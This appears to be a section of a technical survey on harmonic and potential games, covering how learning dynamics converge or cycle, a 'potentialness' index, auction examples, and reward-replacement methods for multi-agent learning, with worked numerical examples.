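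They also show that everyone mixing uniformly is always an equilibrium. If we fix one strategy of player $i$ and add up the balance equations over all the others' choices, the other players' gains cancel, because each of their moves appears in both directions. The remaining terms show that, averaged over the others' choices, the fixed strategy's payoff equals the average payoff across all of $i$'s strategies. This holds for every strategy of player $i$, so player $i$ is indifferent when the others mix uniformly.

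When two players have equally many strategies, a harmonic game is zero-sum once we remove the nonstrategic part. But a zero-sum game need not be harmonic. For example, suppose each of two players chooses whether to demand 1 from the other. Demanding always raises a player's payoff by 1, so the number of players who demand is an exact potential.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, use a broader definition, in which the gains balance after we multiply each by a positive weight attached to the strategy the player would move to. It takes in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies. It also takes in this variant of matching pennies:

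| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Giving weight 5 to the column player's R and weight 1 to everything else balances the gains. With equal weights they don't balance, and the game has a large potential part. The size of a game's harmonic part therefore depends on the definition used. The rest of this section uses equal weights unless otherwise noted.

### Learning when interests conflict

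*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) contrasts learning in the two kinds of game. In a potential game the potential rises as players learn. In a harmonic game, some other quantity stays constant. For matching pennies, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the players choose heads, and let each player shift smoothly towards whichever side is earning more. Under the standard rule of this kind, the replicator equation, the product

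$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, so players who start elsewhere can never reach the equilibrium. They circle it.

Players do worse in discrete rounds. For harmonic games made up of two-player games between pairs, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the follow-the-regularised-leader learning rules described earlier move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate. Each player overshoots because they respond to what the other did a moment ago.

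Play does converge to an equilibrium under the optimistic version of the learning rule, in which each player treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones and counts them once more. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, for any number of players and under a mild condition on the game, play converges and the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. So a large harmonic part prevents some learning rules from converging, but not all.

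### What the nearest potential game says about equilibria

Suppose every deviation gain in a game differs by at most $\delta$ from the corresponding gain in some potential game. No player can gain by deviating from a pure equilibrium of the potential game, so no player can gain more than $\delta$ by deviating from the same strategy profile in the original game. A profile that maximizes the potential is such an equilibrium, so it is an approximate equilibrium of the original game and can be found without searching the original payoffs.

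Candogan and colleagues state the bound in terms of the overall distance $\alpha$, the square root of the sum of the squared harmonic gains. Every $\varepsilon_1$-equilibrium of the nearest potential game is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original with

$$\varepsilon\le\max_i\frac{2\alpha}{\sqrt{k_i}}+\varepsilon_1,$$

where $k_i$ is the number of player $i$'s strategies. In the worked game $\alpha=1$, so the bound is about 1.41. Looking at the gains one by one gives $\delta=0.5$. Both are pessimistic, because (T,L) and (B,R) are exact equilibria of both games.

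The variant of matching pennies illustrates the bound. Its gains round the loop, starting from (T,L) and moving first to (T,R), are 1, 1, 1 and 5. Subtracting the harmonic gain of 2 on each edge leaves −1, −1, −1 and 3, which reverses three of the arrows. The nearest potential game therefore has a pure equilibrium at (T,L), although the original game has none. The theory guarantees only that no player can gain more than 2 by leaving (T,L) in the original game, where the column player can gain 1.

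### Taking turns in a nearly potential game

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near-potential games*, extend the argument to players who move one at a time. They measure the distance between two games by $\delta$, the largest difference in any player's gain from changing strategy alone, and find the nearest potential game by convex optimisation. Players who make better or best replies then reach a set of approximate equilibria that grows with $\delta$.

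If players move only when they gain more than $\delta$, each move raises the nearby potential, so play must stop, and when it stops nobody can gain more than $\delta$. If players also move for smaller gains, they may cycle forever, but the gains in the cycle must be small. Suppose a cycle passes through at most $K$ profiles and one of its moves gains $g$. That move raises the potential by at least $g-\delta$, and each other move lowers it by less than $\delta$, if at all. The potential must return to its starting value, so $g$ is at most $K\delta$.

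This bound is useful for a game with four profiles, but for ten players with three strategies each (59,049 profiles) it gives very little information unless the game has almost no harmonic part. For fictitious play, the 2013 paper proves that the frequencies of play approach a neighbourhood of the mixed equilibria, and this neighbourhood also grows with the distance.

Noisy play needs more care, because it depends on the sizes of gains. Lin and colleagues prove that under the log-linear rule, when noise is high, the nearest potential predicts how much time the players spend at each profile, with an error that shrinks faster than the effect itself. The harmonic part appears as a steady circulation round the loops. At low noise the prediction can fail badly. For the worked game, these are the shares of time at the two equilibria:

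| Noise $\tau$ | Predicted, (B,R) and (T,L) | Actual, (B,R) and (T,L) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% and 27% | 41% and 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% and 11% | 50% and 43% |

As the noise vanishes, the prediction puts all the weight on (B,R), but the actual shares become equal, as we saw earlier. So a harmonic part that changes none of the arrows can still determine which equilibrium players favour in the long run.

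### A single number between 0 and 1

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turn the split into an index:

$$\frac{\text{size of the potential gains}}{\text{size of the potential gains}+\text{size of the harmonic gains}},$$

where "size" is the square root of the sum of squares. It is 1 for exact potential games and 0 for harmonic games. In the worked game the potential gains have squares 6.25, 12.25, 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to 21, and the harmonic gains have squares that add up to 1. The index is $\sqrt{21}/(\sqrt{21}+1)$, or 0.82. Lin and colleagues instead use the harmonic share of the squares, here 1/22. This is the relative squared error of the best potential.

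Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games of each size they considered, with independent payoffs between 0 and 1. As the games got larger, the average index fell and the values clustered more tightly around it. Counting dimensions explains most of this. A potential on $K$ profiles has $K-1$ free values, and the harmonic part has one for each condition in Sen's test. In a random game where every player has the same number of strategies, the squared gains are split between the potential and harmonic parts, on average, in proportion to these counts.

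| Game | Potential dimensions | Harmonic dimensions | Index if the squares divide in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10×10 | 99 | 81 | 0.53 |
| Ten players, three strategies each | 59,048 | 334,612 | 0.30 |

They then tested whether the index predicts if learning converges. All players started by mixing uniformly and in each round raised the probabilities of strategies with higher payoffs, using online mirror descent, a standard learning rule. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, no player could improve their payoff by more than a tiny fraction. Convergence was rare in games with an index below 0.4 and usual in games above 0.6. Drawing the starting strategies at random made little difference.

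The test covered only games with a strict pure equilibrium, the only kind of point where this rule can settle. Among games of the same size, those with a higher index were also more likely to have such an equilibrium. But convergence rates varied widely between games with nearly the same index, so the index predicts convergence better across a large collection of games than for a single game. It is also least informative in the middle of its range, where large two-player random games cluster.

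### How the index can mislead

In a 2×2 game, an index of at least $\sqrt3/(\sqrt3+1)$, or about 0.634, does guarantee a pure equilibrium. If there is no pure equilibrium, the four arrows form a cycle, and the four gains round it are all positive, with sum $S$. The squares of the gains then add up to less than $S^2$. The harmonic part accounts for $S^2/4$ of that total, so the potential part accounts for less than $3S^2/4$, and the index is below the threshold.

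In larger games, a high index does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Suppose each player in matching pennies has a third option, burning 10 units of their own money, which ends the contest and leaves the other player with 0. Nobody will burn money, so the game still has no pure equilibrium. But the large gain from not burning money belongs entirely to the potential part, so the index rises from 0 to 0.88. If burning meant losing 100 units instead, the index would be 0.99.

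A low index need not prevent convergence. Consider the earlier priority game with two drivers and two levels, in which the first driver wins ties. Around the loop that starts with the second driver raising their level, the gains are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the harmonic part, 0.5 per move, leaves potential gains of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the index is 0.5. Every improvement path still ends, as in all games of this kind.

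If each driver is now charged 0.01 for choosing level 1, the gains become 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. The index falls only from 0.5 to 0.495, but all four gains are now positive, so there is no pure equilibrium and play now cycles. Lin and colleagues prove that any price between 0 and 1 has this effect in priority games with at least one conflict between drivers. The price doesn't change the harmonic gains, because each driver's charge depends only on their own choice. They also state that neither part's size predicts whether a pure equilibrium exists.

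This is consistent with the random-game results, because random games have no small prices or ruinous strategies built in, and the index separates typical games well. For a particular game with a known structure, it is better to look at the arrows.

### Auctions and contests

Economic games have such structure, and Bichler and colleagues computed the index for several of them, with two bidders who each choose from a grid of possible bids. Making the grid finer barely changed the index. The index was very low for the all-pay auction, where losing bidders also pay their bids. It was much higher for first-price and second-price auctions and for Tullock contests, where a bidder's chance of winning is proportional to their bid. The learning rule converged in the games with the higher index but not in the all-pay auction, which has no pure equilibrium when the bidders know each other's values.

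They also found that first-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts. For two bidders, this follows from the loop test. The winner $i$ pays their own bid $a_i$ in a first-price auction and the other's bid $a_j$ in a second-price auction. Switching from second price to first price therefore raises bidder 1's payment by $a_1-a_2$ if bidder 1 wins, and raises bidder 2's payment by $a_2-a_1$ if bidder 2 wins. In either case, bidder 1's increase minus bidder 2's is $a_1-a_2$, which is a function of $a_1$ alone plus a function of $a_2$ alone. All loop sums of the change in payoffs are therefore zero, so the change has an exact potential and does not change the harmonic part.

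A further experiment mixed each game's potential and harmonic parts in varying proportions. Each game had its own threshold, above which a strict pure equilibrium appeared and the learning rule began to converge. Games that started with a higher index had lower thresholds.

The index was higher when each bidder knew only their own value, and it increased with the number of possible values. With two or four values, the all-pay auction had a pure equilibrium, in which each bidder's bid depends on their value, and learning found it. These games had only four possible bids and only strategies in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid, because the number of strategies grows too fast for larger games.

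### Replacing the game

A designer who controls the players' rewards, as in training a group of learning programs, can go further and swap the game for one with a potential. The nearest exact potential game is one choice, but it can reverse a player's preferences. Lakheshar and Rezagholi give an algorithm that never does this. It builds an ordinal potential by merging cycles, in three steps:

1. Sort the profiles into groups as in the earlier test for an ordinal potential, so that profiles on a common cycle end up together.
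2. Give the value 0 to every group with no arrows coming in.
3. Go through the other groups in the order of the arrows. Each gets the largest total, over its incoming arrows, of the value where the arrow starts plus the gain along it.

Every player then receives this value as their reward. The worked game has nothing to merge, and the reward is 2 at (T,L), 4 at (B,R) and 0 elsewhere.

Every strict equilibrium of the original game stays an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the new game uses a strategy that another strategy always beats in the original. But every profile on a cycle gets the same reward as the rest of its group. In the variant of matching pennies with the payoff of 5, all four profiles form one cycle, so every reward becomes zero and any choice of strategies is an equilibrium. The nearest exact potential game reversed three of this game's arrows, whereas merging the cycle erases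 all four.

If the players then settle at (T,R), their original payoffs add up to 1, compared with 1⅓ in the original mixed equilibrium. If the 5 is replaced by a general $h>1$, the loss is $(h-1)/(2+2h)$. Lakheshar and Rezagholi call this loss arbitrarily large, but it is always less than one half.

Merging can also change which outcome looks best. In the earlier version of matching pennies where both players may pass, passing together is the only pure equilibrium. The algorithm assigns 2 to that profile and 3 to each of the four profiles on the pennies cycle. All four become equilibria, and players who follow the new rewards prefer them to passing together.

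Lakheshar and Rezagholi tested the method on 1,000 random games in each of two sizes, using the replicator equation to simulate learning from random starting points.

| | 10×10 | 4×4×4 |
|---|---|---|
| Converged with new rewards | 96.6% | 90.6% |
| Converged with original rewards | 8.6% | 11.8% |
| Final average original payoff, after training on new rewards | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Final average original payoff, after training on original rewards | 0.79 | 0.69 |

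The gap in convergence somewhat overstates the benefit. Each original game was stopped after as many steps as its replacement had needed, so slower games could not finish. A replacement with large flat areas also lets players stop at profiles that someone would want to leave under the original payoffs. Average payoffs are a more informative comparison, and training on the replacement's rewards lowered them by only 1 to 4%.

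Lakheshar and Rezagholi also suggest using the new rewards only for an initial period and then restoring the original ones, so that players first learn where their interests agree. Their experiments used the new rewards throughout.
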